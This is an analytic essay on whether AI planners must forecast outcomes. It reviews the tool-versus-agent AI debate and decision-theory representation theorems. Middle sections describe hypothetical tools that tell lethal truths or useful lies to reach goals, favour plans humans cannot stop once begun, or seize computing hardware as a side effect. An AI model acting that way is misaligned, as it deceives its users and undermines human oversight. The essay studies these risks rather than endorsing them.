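# Whether making good plans already requires predicting their outcomes

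## What are a plan, a score and a forecast?

Planning means choosing and ordering actions to reach a goal. People plan journeys, harvests and surgical operations, and programmers have written planning software since the earliest days of artificial intelligence (AI). Hendler, Tate and Drummond (1990) described the aim of that work as systems that can produce a set of actions which one can expect to lead to a desired goal. If one can expect this, someone or something has presumably worked out what the actions would bring about, but it is less obvious that the planner must have done so. For example, a commuter may take the quicker road every morning out of habit, and the choice is just as good even though they never think about arrival times.

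The question became practical in a debate about the safety of advanced AI. Some participants proposed building a "tool AI", which would report its best plan to a person instead of carrying it out. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea to Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and his discussions in 2011 with the programmer Jaan Tallinn. Karnofsky and his critics disagreed about how safe such a tool would be, but both sides assumed that a machine ranks candidate plans by predicting their outcomes. Whether that is true depends a good deal on how we define a plan, a ranking and a prediction.

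### Plans and scores

A plan is a sequence of steps proposed as a way to reach a goal, possibly with branches of the form "if this happens, do that". A planner is any person or system that produces plans. It doesn't have to carry them out itself. Hendler and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the planner ideally passes its plan to a robot, a manufacturing system or some other machine, which follows it. An outcome is anything that happens because a person or machine carries out the plan, whether or not anybody wanted it.

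Most goals allow more than one plan, so a planner needs some way to compare plans. A plan's score is the number or grade the planner uses to rank it against other plans. Suppose a commuter can take one of two routes. Route A takes 30 minutes on 80% of days and 60 minutes on the other 20%, when traffic is jammed. Route B always takes 40 minutes. The mean time on route A is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 36 minutes.

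| | Clear day (80%) | Jammed day (20%) | Mean time | Chance of arriving within 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 30 min | 60 min | 36 min | 80% |
| Route B | 40 min | 40 min | 40 min | 100% |

A is better by four minutes if the goal is the lowest mean time, but B is better if the goal is to catch a train that leaves in 45 minutes. The ranking changes even though the roads and traffic are the same, so a complete account of the traffic would not settle the choice without a goal.

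A score also leaves out some of the facts behind it. No journey on route A takes its mean time of 36 minutes. Someone who knows only the two means, 36 and 40 minutes, can choose the route that is faster on average but cannot tell which is safer for catching the train.

A plan with branches can do better than one without. If a reliable traffic report is broadcast before the roads divide, the commuter can plan to "take A, unless the report mentions a jam, then take B". This takes 30 minutes on clear days and 40 on the rest. The mean is 32 minutes, which is lower than for either simpler plan, and like B, the plan always gets the commuter there within 45 minutes, in time for the train.

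Computer scientists have a standard way to describe such problems. Nau (2025), in *Lecture slides for Acting, Planning, and Learning*, describes planning as relying on "prediction + search". The planner predicts what the available actions will do from descriptions of them, then searches through the predicted states for a good way to organise the actions. The *Lecture slides* on state-transition systems define a finite set of states *S*, a finite set of actions *A*, and a function γ that gives the next state for each action in every state where the action is possible. A plan is a list of actions ⟨*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ⟩. From the starting state *s*₀, the first action leads to *s*₁ = γ(*s*₀, *a*₁), the second to *s*₂ = γ(*s*₁, *a*₂), and so on. Each action has a cost, which may stand for money, time or something else, and the sum of the costs can serve as the plan's score. By default, each action costs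 1, so the sum is the number of steps.

The textbook name for γ is the "prediction function". Every planner in this framework predicts, because a method without γ would not count as planning. That convention suits a textbook, but it can't help us find out whether good plans require prediction, because it makes the answer yes by definition. The wider definition of a planner above therefore includes the commuter with a habit as well as the program with a function γ.

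### Forecasts, world models and policies

A forecast is a prediction of outcomes. In business, people tend to confuse forecasts with plans and targets. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos separate them in *Forecasting, planning and goals*, part of their OTexts textbook on forecasting. They define forecasting as predicting the future as accurately as the available information allows, and goals as what one would like to happen. Planning responds to both by finding the actions that would make the forecasts match the goals, so on this account too the forecast comes before the plan.

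To rank plans A and B, a commuter needs to predict what would happen if they took A and what would happen if they took B. "The motorway will probably jam this morning" is a different kind of forecast, because it holds whatever the commuter does.

A planner's predictions can be explicit or implicit. An explicit forecast is a prediction of outcomes that the planner computes and that somebody could read out before the planner chooses. A navigation program makes explicit forecasts when it works out an arrival time for each route and ranks the routes by those times. An implicit forecast is predictive information that shapes the planner's choices but that the planner never states. For example, a commuter who has driven both roads for a year may have settled on route A because it was quicker on average. She may have no idea how often A jams, but her habit depends on it. If A had jammed on 40% of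 days, it would have averaged 42 minutes and she would have settled on B. Her habit therefore carries information about traffic, but only in a form that helps her choose between the two roads, and nobody could work out from it her chance of catching the train.

One common source of explicit forecasts is a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the present state and an action. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists three properties that separate a world model from other predictors. First, it predicts what follows a specific action. Second, a planner can apply it repeatedly, feeding each predicted state back in, to obtain a trajectory. Third, some later process uses the predictions to make decisions. An ordinary weather forecast lacks the first property, because the weather does not depend on which road the commuter takes. A world model of the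 commute would start from "car at home, 8:00" and the action "take route A", and might return "car at the bridge, 8:15". Given that state and the action "drive on", it might return "car at the office, 8:30". Since route A is sometimes jammed, a better model would return probabilities for several possible next states, and the planner would have to follow more than one of them.

World models leave things out. Zidan and colleagues stress that a world model only has to represent enough of the external world for useful prediction and control. A model of the commute might track the car, the clock and the traffic, but not the noise the car makes as it passes a hospital on route A. If the commuter ranks the roads by time alone, the noise is a side effect, meaning an outcome of the plan that its score does not count. It would still be a side effect if the model predicted it exactly. An outcome can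 be missing from the score, the forecast or both.

Some writers use the term more broadly. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, counts as a world model any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. He adds that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world. Under such a broad definition, the claim that good planners have world models is hard to deny and therefore uninteresting. The claim is worth arguing about only under the narrower definition, in which the model has to predict a next state.

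A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. "Take B when there is a train to catch, and otherwise A" is a policy. In Zhu's notation, a policy is π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *g*), the probability of taking action *a*ₜ given the task *g* and the history *h*ₜ of everything the system has observed and done so far. This expression doesn't include outcomes. Developers can obtain a policy without building a world model, for instance by model-free learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward, without learning what each action does to the world. Zhu nonetheless thinks that effective decisions "often" require a policy to capture relevant parts of the environment implicitly. Zidan and colleagues similarly say that model-free systems hold their knowledge more implicitly, in the numbers that training adjusts, which makes it harder for researchers to interpret.

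The word "predict" has a second use in machine learning that can cause confusion. Zhu points out that a policy is a kind of predictive model, since it predicts which action comes next in a given situation. For example, a system that has learned to copy human drivers predicts what a human driver would do at each junction. It can predict that a good driver would turn left without predicting what lies round the corner, and only the second prediction is a forecast in the sense that matters for ranking plans.

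### Tools and agents

An agent chooses actions and carries them out itself. Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 critique of a non-profit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, contrasts agents with tools by comparing their instructions. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given existing data. The agent then carries out that action, whereas the tool reports it to the user, along with the intermediate outcomes it would probably cause and other actions that would also do well. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which, as he had pointed out in an earlier exchange with Tallinn (2011), doesn't drive your car. As he understood it, the program considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one for the user to follow or ignore.

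Tallinn thought the gap between a tool and an agent was narrow, because someone could turn the tool into a powerful agent by adding a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it for its best action and carries that action out. The tool and the agent share a ranking step, so an argument about what a planner must predict to rank plans well should apply to both. But an agent can observe the result of each step and correct its course, so it may need less foresight than a tool that delivers a complete plan and gets no feedback.

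### Three claims of different strength

"Planning involves prediction" can mean at least three things.

The weak claim is that whether one plan is better than another depends on their outcomes. If route A jams on a fraction *p* of days, its mean time is 30 + 30*p* minutes. For someone who wants the lowest mean time, A is therefore better than the other route, which takes 40 minutes, only if *p* is below one third. This doesn't imply that the planner has any predictive information, since a commuter who chooses by tossing a coin can pick the better route without any.

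The middle claim is that a good planner must hold predictive information, stated or not. "Good" has to mean reliably good, because otherwise the lucky coin-tosser would be a counterexample. The commuter with a habit fits the claim, because she would have formed a different habit if the traffic had been different. A harder case is the lodger who follows a note on the fridge that reads "take A". He does as well as she does as long as the traffic stays the same. Whoever wrote the note presumably timed the roads, so predictive information did go into the plan, but the lodger has only two words of it. Defenders of the middle claim can reply that those two words are themselves a little predictive information, or that the real planner is the person who wrote the note. Both replies seem fair, and both show that the claim must specify where the information has to be, when, and how much of it is needed.

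The strong claim is that a good planner must compute a forecast that is explicit and covers everything that matters. The middle claim requires neither, and a planner can meet one requirement without the other. The commuter's information is not explicit. The navigation program's forecast of arrival times is explicit but omits the noise outside the hospital. "Everything that matters" has to include what matters to the people the plan affects, including the patients. If it covered only what enters the score, the strong claim would be easier to defend but would imply nothing about side effects.

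The strong claim implies the middle one, since an explicit forecast is predictive information, but the reverse does not hold. Hardly anyone would dispute the weak claim, but its obviousness does not support the other two, though it can seem to.

The difference matters for safety. If the strong claim held, a tool that writes plans would already contain a forecast of any harm its plan would do, and a user could ask for it. Karnofsky expected a tool to allow "transparent views" into its reasoning and predictions. If the strong claim fails, a system with no information about the harm can still produce a plan that scores very well, and questioning the system won't reveal the harm.

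Even an explicit forecast may be hard to use. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), a response to Karnofsky, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. The explanation for a pawn move would be a search tree of billions of possible move sequences, ending in positions that a separate formula has rated. These forecasts are explicit by the definition above, but no chess player could read through them before running out of time.

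## Who claimed that planning already involves prediction?

The assumption that planning involves prediction entered the debate before Karnofsky had a name for tool AI. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) is an edited transcript of a call and the emails that followed over the next six weeks. During the call, Karnofsky said that if people could design a computer to calculate how the world would look after different possible actions, they could also design it to report the results instead of acting on them. He wanted to show that such a machine need not act. He assumed that it would work by calculating these outcomes, and Tallinn accepted this. Tallinn worried about the calculation itself, because a powerful machine might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to find or test its answer.

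On 13 May Karnofsky wrote the idea down as a two-line program. The first line passes some data and a hypothetical action to `prediction_function`, and the second prints the result. This program predicts but doesn't plan, since the user must think of the action and judge the outcome. Two days later he compared the machine to Google Maps. The user would state a goal and receive instructions for reaching it, with ways to view the intermediate and final outcomes. He wrote a program for this version on 18 May.

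### A loop around a prediction

The second program loops through every possible action, predicts the outcome, scores it and keeps the best action found so far. The table shows this line by line for the commuter who wants the lowest mean travel time.

| Part of the program | What it does | The commuter's case |
|---|---|---|
| `construct_utility_function` | Turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes | Fewer minutes score higher |
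| `foreach` | Takes the possible actions one at a time | Route A, then route B |
| `prediction_function` | Works out the outcome of the action from a fixed set of data | A: 30 minutes on 80% of days, 60 on the rest; B: 40 minutes |
| `utility_function` | Scores the predicted outcome | A: −36; B: −40 |
| Comparison with `$leading_utility` | Keeps the action if it beats the best score so far | Keeps A, then rejects B |
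| `report` | Shows the winning action, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and conditions | Route A, with likely arrival times |

Karnofsky asked Tallinn which of these functions worried him. Karnofsky thought only `prediction_function` had to do anything that existing people and computers couldn't. He pictured it as the human way of turning data into predictions, running on better hardware.

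`utility_function` receives only a predicted outcome, so it cannot score route A higher on the grounds that A has worked well before or that an experienced driver recommended it. Suppose a programmer replaced the prediction and scoring lines with a single function that grades the action directly. The loop would still compare actions and pick one, and it would pick equally well if the grades ranked the actions in the same order. Such a grade might still turn out to be a forecast, but that would need an argument. The only loss would be in `report`, which would have no arrival times to show.

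Karnofsky argued on 22 June that to consider several paths of action, a computer must apparently be able to estimate the consequences of an action without performing it, as people do. This is the clearest statement of the claim in the emails, but it only rules out trying every plan in the real world to see what happens. The commuter with a habit, for example, hasn't driven today's journey yet, and she doesn't estimate how long it will take either. Karnofsky was answering a different question, though, which was whether running `prediction_function` could itself do harm.

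### Narrow, or an oracle in disguise

Tallinn had replied on 25 May that he was "definitely concerned about" `prediction_function`. He asked whether Karnofsky's tool would need a complete oracle inside it. He took the term "oracle" from a book that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was then writing, where it means an AI that answers questions. Tallinn reasoned that if an oracle could answer some questions that the tool could not, the tool would make poor predictions wherever those questions mattered.

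The next day he turned this into a dilemma. The tool might be a narrow AI, safe only because it fell well below human level at something crucial, such as programming or predicting people. Otherwise it was really an oracle, and seemed safe only because people imagined it working in a narrow domain. Karnofsky's example of a goal for the machine, "become powerful", illustrates the second case. A program can plan a drive if it knows about roads, but to plan how to gain power it would have to predict how rivals, officials and markets would behave.

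The dilemma assumes that a planner must predict well in every domain relevant to its plans. The manager's mood is relevant to a commute, but a navigation program ranks the routes correctly without any information about it, because the mood is the same whichever road the commuter takes. Tallinn never asked how much of what a tool failed to predict would have changed its ranking of plans.

Karnofsky came close to the same point by describing a planner with limited predictive ability. He thought a tool might easily design superweapons and cure every disease yet be unable to improve its own predictive algorithm, since evolution had formed the human one over millions of years of trial and error. He also doubted that any intelligence could predict people very precisely, because people are much smarter than insects but cannot precisely predict what a given insect will do. Such a tool would make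 excellent plans despite large gaps in its predictions, but he used the example only to argue about self-improvement.

On 21 June Tallinn gave up the first half of his dilemma and agreed to assume that the tool was an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as better than the best human teams at every intellectual task. This made him more suspicious of the loop. A day later he called the prediction function "a rug" under which Karnofsky could sweep every potential problem. He wanted proof that running the computation would have no side effects, such as seizing more hardware. Karnofsky saw only a mathematical formula applied to data and could not see how it would interfere with the world.

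By 24 June, Tallinn put the chance of Karnofsky's scenario at below 10%, and probably below 1%. The scenario required the first AGI to be such a tool, to have no harmful effects of its own, and never to help anyone build another kind of AGI. Karnofsky concluded that they disagreed more about philosophy and social science than about computer science. They had agreed, without discussing it, on whether a program must predict outcomes to rank plans, which is a computer science question.

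### The score loses its prediction

Karnofsky's 2012 essay does not include the prediction function. The first step that a tool shares with an agent is now to calculate the best action. He adds, though he is "not highly confident", that intelligence seems to involve two separable steps before any action is taken: considering several possible actions and scoring each one. He doesn't say how the actions are scored. This claim is weaker than the one in the loop, because even a planner that scores routes by habit would satisfy it.

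The tool needs forecasts again in its second step, when it reports likely intermediate outcomes. The car's position at 8:15 can't be worked out from a mean time of 36 minutes, so the tool must predict it either while scoring the route or afterwards for the user. If afterwards, the forecast on the screen may have played no part in the ranking. Karnofsky describes the report as a summary of the calculation, which assumes that the forecast came first.

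His examples of existing tools don't show whether planning requires prediction. He thought the factors Google Maps used included distance, which is a fact about the road, and likely traffic, which is a forecast. Another of his examples, the IBM computer Watson that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, can display its leading answers with a score for each. Those scores presumably rate how likely each answer is to be correct, and Watson can compute them without predicting what will happen if it gives an answer.

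In the essay, Karnofsky also responds to some critics who had argued that a tool might need to gather information to score its options, and that gathering information is a way of acting. He replies that a tool treats its data as fixed and, if more data would help, can list what to collect and why. He also objects to releasing even a carefully designed agent, because complex plans usually fail without feedback. The same objection applies to a tool whose user never reports back.

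### Perfect prediction is not enough

In his 2012 reply, Yudkowsky identified four unexplained components in Karnofsky's loop. He called them "magical", a term of art for parts whose workings are still missing from the design. They were an understanding of what the user wants, a world model for working out the consequences of actions, a planning element that finds a good path without exploring every possible action, and a way to explain the result to the user. Karnofsky had written functions for all of these except the planning element, which he had replaced with an instruction to go through all possible actions.

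Yudkowsky pointed out that Google Maps does not check every route. If he were designing it, he would begin with A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard method for finding the cheapest path through a network. A* repeatedly extends the partial route for which

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

is smallest, where *g*(*n*) is the cost of reaching point *n* and *h*(*n*) is an estimate of the cost from there to the destination. For a route planner that minimises distance, *h* could be the straight-line distance. If *h* never overestimates, A* finds the cheapest route. A faster version multiplies *h* by a weight *w* greater than 1, and then guarantees only that the route costs at most *w* times the minimum. With a weight of 1.5 and a best possible time of 30 minutes, the program might return a route that takes 45. Two planners can therefore share the same forecasts and the same scoring rule and still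 recommend different plans.

The Rubik's Cube shows that planning can be hard even without uncertainty about the world. Anyone can calculate exactly what a sequence of turns will do to a cube and count the turns. But each move can be any of 18 turns, which allows about 10²⁵ sequences of 20 moves, and a computer checking a billion of them every second would need about 400 million years. There is also no simple way to measure how many moves separate one position from another. By Yudkowsky's account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer.

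He used the cube to argue against Karnofsky's picture of human prediction running on faster hardware. An unaided human brain can't produce 20-move solutions. People found them by studying the puzzle's structure and then writing programs that search in a different way, and a planner that outdid humanity at such problems would have to be capable of original research. He expected any real planner to produce a good answer rather than the best one, shaped partly by the user's goals and partly by which answers the program happens to find easily.

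All of this shows that good planning takes more than prediction, but not that it requires prediction, and Yudkowsky offered no argument that it does. He made his list by taking Karnofsky's design at face value, and it includes a world model because the design did. Tallinn had likewise criticized the prediction function as dangerous without disputing that a planner needs one.

### Predicting the plan or the report

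Yudkowsky borrowed another example from a reader's comment. A patient asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The machine replies that he can't, that he will soon die, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient believes it and ends his life, so the disease is gone at no cost and the prediction was accurate.

The machine in this story has predicted how the patient will react to its answer. Karnofsky's program allows this because it never specifies what "the outcome of an action" means when someone else has to carry the action out. One commenter noticed that `prediction_function` could be working out what happens if people follow the plan or what happens if the program displays it. The two hardly differ for a route finder, but the difference is fatal for the patient, because the answer contains no treatment for him to follow and all the harm comes from reading it.

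Yudkowsky thought that changing the score would only change the form of the problem. A machine that chose what to tell people by the results, not by accuracy, might choose a useful falsehood. If it scored outcomes by the user's happiness, it would have a reason to persuade the user to take drugs.

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) applies the same reasoning to a tool with an ambitious goal. The tool's best plan might be a long series of commands that mean nothing to the reader, who would have to rely on the tool's summary. If the plan began with a series of killings, people would stop following it after the first deaths, so it would be a poor way to reach the goal. Armstrong concluded that the tool would favour plans that people could not stop once started, or would not want to stop until it was too late.

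That conclusion depends on the tool predicting how people respond to its advice, and a designer could leave that prediction out. *Superintelligence 16*, an online reading-group post from 2014 on Bostrom's book, contrasts two machines meant to increase paperclip production. The first searches for something to say to the user that would lead to many paperclips, which may well be a lie. The second searches for a plan that would produce many paperclips if the user carried it out. It will rank a horrifying plan above a more persuasive one that yields fewer paperclips, so its search doesn't reward making a plan sound better than it is. Forecasting less makes the planner safer in this case, although the user might still overlook how perversely the instructions would work out.

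One commenter on *Tools versus agents* came closer than Karnofsky or his critics to defending the shared assumption. The commenter wrote that a plan's expected consequences give a natural basis for measuring its quality, and that without them it may be harder to specify what a good plan is. That is a fair reason to define good plans by their consequences. But this definition doesn't provide a method for finding a good plan, and the planner may be able to use a different test that agrees with it.

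### A dissent about maps

Some readers thought Yudkowsky had answered a more ambitious proposal than the one that appealed to them. One described tool AI as decision support, in which a person represents the world as a network, marks a start and an end, and runs a standard algorithm, such as A*, to find a path between them. Yudkowsky had argued that even a tool needs specialists who can look at a program's equations and foresee what it would do in the real world. The commenter wrote that there are "no dark secrets lurking in the soul of A*", and so saw little need for that skill in building a route finder.

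The same reader admitted that reducing the world to a network is very hard. Someone has to measure or estimate how long each road takes before A* can add up the numbers, and A* would work the same way if the numbers were prices. So even if the dissent is right, planning still involves prediction, though most of it happens when the map is made and not during the search. If the map has the wrong time for a bridge, A* can return the wrong route even when the search runs correctly.

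Other commenters replied that Karnofsky had explicitly been discussing AGI, for which nobody can draw the map in advance. The dissenter gave a good example of how the map can become inadequate even for a modest tool. Suppose a program uses labour statistics and economic models to advise schoolchildren on careers. For a single pupil, it can treat the rewards of being a doctor as given. But if every school adopts it and it sends too many pupils into medicine, those rewards fall and the data behind its advice is no longer accurate. To rank careers correctly, the program would then have to predict the effects of its own recommendations.

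Another reader asked what a tool could show its user besides each option's expected utility, which is its average score weighted by probability. A navigation program can show distances and driving times. For a more general plan, expected utilities are little help to a user who suspects the scoring rule is wrong. The tool could describe the consequences in words, but turning raw calculations into a description people understand would itself take considerable intelligence, and the user would have no separate way to check the process that wrote it.

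Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued over a technical version of this problem in the comments, using the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of a general agent. AIXI predicts its future by weighing a huge range of programs that might be producing its inputs. Yudkowsky observed that these programs only have to match AIXI's observations, which arrive as zeros and ones. One program might represent the world as atoms and another as a grid of simple cells, and AIXI's designers would not know how to interpret either. AIXI makes explicit forecasts, but only of its own inputs, and nobody could look up in them whether a person had been hurt.

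Karnofsky answered that a good interface often overcomes this difficulty in ordinary software. They disagreed about the program that won the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how viewers would rate films. Yudkowsky said the program blended 107 algorithms, which would make it hard to find out why it had made a given prediction. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good ways to see the reasons, but he relied only on intuition and said he might look into it.

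### From prediction to search, services and imitation

Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, sorts possible AI systems into tools and the three types Tallinn had mentioned in 2011: oracles, genies, which fulfil wishes, and sovereigns, which have an open-ended mandate to act. The reading group's notes in *Superintelligence 15* record two of Bostrom's observations that bear on Tallinn's dilemma. He observed that narrow oracles with superhuman ability, such as pocket calculators, already exist, and that anyone able to build a good general oracle could probably also build a generally capable AI.

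Bostrom shifted the emphasis from prediction to search when he discussed powerful tools. *Superintelligence 16* says he seems to assume that such a tool would search through many possible solutions for one that meets some criterion. The criterion can be based on predicted outcomes, but it doesn't have to be. For example, a program that searches for a mathematical proof can check each line against the rules of logic without predicting any event in the world. The post also questions whether a tool would need to search. It imagines one that listens to the user's plan and predicts the main consequences, perhaps by transforming the incoming data directly, without comparing alternatives.

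In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler expected separate AI services for separate tasks rather than a single general planner, according to *Book Review* (2019), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Google Translate and the Go program AlphaGo are already separate systems in this way. A service turns an input into an output and has no goals of its own in the world. Drexler gave translation as an example of a service that could become superintelligent and remain safe, and a translator doesn't have to predict what readers will do with the text. A planning service would turn a goal and a situation into a plan. This description doesn't specify whether the service makes a forecast while producing the plan.

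Computer scientists still use the older assumption as a definition, as in Nau's 2025 lecture slides. In the debate about tools and agents, however, chatbots gave people a different kind of planner to think about. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023), a forum post, asks how the predictions of 2012 had fared. One commenter credited Karnofsky with something like foresight of generative AI, but thought Gwern Branwen's rival prediction was winning because developers were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could.

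Another commenter thought that a robot controlled by a language model, if told to fill a cauldron, would probably do so without flooding the room, even though safety researchers had used this task to show how hard it is to give a machine a sensible goal. A third attributed this to training, because language models first learn to imitate human writing and so learn what people mean by their requests. If that is right, such a model can write a sensible plan because it learned from text by sensible people. No programmer gave it a list of possible actions, a `prediction_function` or a scoring rule, although training may have produced something inside it that serves the same purpose.

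## Is scoring a plan the same as forecasting its outcome?

A planner may have no `prediction_function` and still forecast, if a good score for a plan is itself a forecast in disguise. The argument that it is starts from decision theory, the study of how beliefs and values should guide choices. Decision theorists usually measure the quality of a plan by its expected value:

*V*(plan) = Σ *P*(outcome | plan) × *U*(outcome)

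*P*(outcome | plan) is the probability of an outcome if someone carries out the plan. *U*(outcome) is the outcome's utility, a number for how good it is. The plan's value is the sum (Σ) of probability times utility over all possible outcomes. If the commuter minds every minute on the road equally, the utility of a trip is minus its length in minutes. Route A then has a value of 0.8 × (−30) + 0.2 × (−60) = −36, and route B has a value of −40.

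Only *P* and *U* appear on the right-hand side. If the goal stays the same, so does *U*, and the correct ranking can change only when *P* changes. A planner that keeps ranking plans correctly as the traffic changes must therefore be responding to something that varies with *P*. So its rankings carry information about the probabilities of outcomes, whether or not it computes them. This argument seems sound to me, but the amount of information can be tiny.

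### How much one ranking reveals

Suppose a planner ranks A above B for someone who wants the lowest mean time. As before, the mean time on A is 30 + 30*p* minutes, where *p* is the chance of a jam, so A beats B's 40 minutes only if *p* is below 1/3. The ranking therefore implies only that the planner acts as if *p* is below 1/3.

| Chance of a jam, as the planner sees it | Mean time on A | Route ranked first | Chance that A gets the commuter to her train |
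|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31.5 min | A | 95% |
| 30% | 39 min | A | 70% |
| 40% | 42 min | B | 60% |

A planner that estimates a 5% chance that A misses the train gives the same advice as one that estimates 30%, although the second estimate is six times as high.

Even the limit of 1/3 depends on the planner's other figures. If the planner assumed that a jammed journey lasts 90 minutes, the mean time on A would be 30 + 60*p*, and ranking A first would imply that *p* is below 1/6. If it ranked roads by length instead, we couldn't infer anything about jams from its preference for A.

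More comparisons narrow the possible range of *p*. If a third road always takes 35 minutes, a planner that ranks A behind this road but ahead of B acts as if *p* lies between 1/6 and 1/3. Giving the planner a range of goals can narrow the interval further. If the planner displays its score for A, 36 minutes, anyone who knows A's two possible journey times can solve 30 + 30*p* = 36 and find that *p* is exactly 20%.

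### Savage's theorem

The statistician Leonard Savage took this kind of inference to its limit in his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*. He showed that a rich enough set of preferences determines a complete set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out his theorem in terms of states, outcomes and acts. A state is a way the world might be that the chooser cannot control, such as a jam on the motorway. An outcome is something the chooser cares about, such as a 30-minute journey. An act assigns an outcome to every state, so route A is the act "30 minutes if clear, 60 if jammed". Savage's version of expected value for an act *f* is

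*U*(*f*) = Σ *u*(*f*(*s*ᵢ)) × *P*(*s*ᵢ)

where *s*ᵢ is one of the states, *f*(*s*ᵢ) is the outcome of the act in that state, and *u* is the utility of the outcome.

The theorem applies to anyone whose preferences obey six axioms:

1. She can compare any two acts, and if she likes *g* at least as much as *f*, and *h* at least as much as *g*, then she likes *h* at least as much as *f*.
2. When she compares two acts, she ignores the states in which both have the same outcome.
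3. Her ranking of outcomes does not depend on the state in which they occur.
4. If she would rather bet on one event than another, she keeps that preference when the prize changes.
5. There are at least two acts between which she is not indifferent.
6. She can divide the states so finely that adding a terrible outcome to an act in any one piece would not reverse her preference between that act and another.

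Savage proved that for such a person there is exactly one probability function *P*, and a utility function *u*, for which she always prefers the act with the higher *U*(*f*). Only the zero point and unit of *u* are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

Bets show why this works. Suppose the commuter would rather bet on the motorway jamming than on three coin tosses all coming up heads, which has a chance of 1/8, when the prize is the same. But she would rather bet on two tosses both coming up heads, which has a chance of 1/4, than on the jam. She then acts as if the chance of a jam is between 1/8 and 1/4. Bets on longer series of tosses can make this interval arbitrarily narrow, and the sixth axiom guarantees that events with such small probabilities exist.

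The theorem requires far more preferences than a planner normally has. Savage's chooser must rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including a road that takes 60 minutes when clear and 30 when jammed. A navigation program ranks only the roads that exist, and those rankings might fit many different probabilities. If real planners had all the preferences the theorem requires, it would seem to prove the middle claim, that a good planner must hold predictive information.

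The axioms also require consistency, not accuracy. A commuter who wrongly believes that the motorway jams nine days out of ten can obey all six and choose the slower road every morning. She would be a bad planner, even though the theorem would assign her a 90% probability for a jam.

### Acting as if

Many decision theorists accept that one can describe a planner as using probabilities, which is a weaker claim than saying that it uses them. According to an Encyclopedia.com article, also called *Decision Theory*, rational choosers merely act as if they maximise expected utility. The theory is a way to assess the results of a decision procedure, and choosers may use a procedure other than calculating expected utility.

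Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that describing a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic doesn't make it one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes, whose choices obey Savage's axioms, the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and knows how to endanger her, yet he still chooses the action that keeps her safe. Savage's theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, though these no longer match his beliefs and desires.

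Meacham and Weisberg argue that calling such a Holmes psychologically impossible adds an assumption about how minds work that does not follow from the theorem. If the assumption is empirical, the evidence on human choice is against it. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No assignment of utilities makes both choices maximise expected utility. If "belief" instead means whatever the theorem assigns, the link between choice and belief holds by definition, and it is unclear why the link should matter to anyone interested in actual beliefs.

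The psychological evidence applies less to machines, since programmers could write software that obeys the axioms. But the logical gap remains. Easwaran (2014) makes the same point in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* without relying on human error, noting that the theorems don't show that the probabilities they construct match anyone's degrees of belief.

Zynda (2000) argued in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we simply assume that the chooser maximises expected utility. Suppose a program stores 0.64 for a clear road and 0.04 for a jam. These cannot be probabilities, because they add up to 0.68 instead of 1. But if the program weights the journey times by the square roots of these numbers, 0.8 and 0.2, it gets the same 36 minutes as a program that stores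 0.8 and 0.2 as probabilities.

This program may seem to hold ordinary probabilities in an odd notation. A draft paper, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, takes up this worry and proposes an account of when two such descriptions are equivalent. The square roots seem to me to be just a different notation. Anyone who knows the rule can recover the probabilities, so the program still contains a forecast of the traffic.

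### The same choices from different forecasts

A more serious difficulty arises if an outcome can matter more in one state than in another. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, sets out the algebra, which goes back to work by Jacques Drèze in 1961 and which Teddy Seidenfeld and his co-authors later stressed. Take any probabilities *p* that fit someone's choices, and any other probabilities *q* that are never zero. Multiply the utilities in each state by *p*/*q* for that state. The new probabilities and the new utilities give every act the same score as before, because the *q*s cancel:

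*q* × (*p*/*q*) × *u* = *p* × *u*

Suppose one commuter believes that the motorway jams on 20% of days and minds every minute equally. A second believes that it jams on 50% of days, and she weights each minute by *p*/*q*, the first commuter's probability divided by her own. That weight is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 on clear days and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 on jammed days, so a minute matters a quarter as much to her when there is a jam, perhaps because her manager is stuck in the same traffic.

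| | First commuter | Second commuter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a jam | 20% | 50% |
| Utility of a minute on a clear day | −1 | −1.6 |
| Utility of a minute on a jammed day | −1 | −0.4 |
| Score of route A | −24 − 12 = −36 | −24 − 12 = −36 |
| Score of route B | −32 − 8 = −40 | −32 − 8 = −40 |

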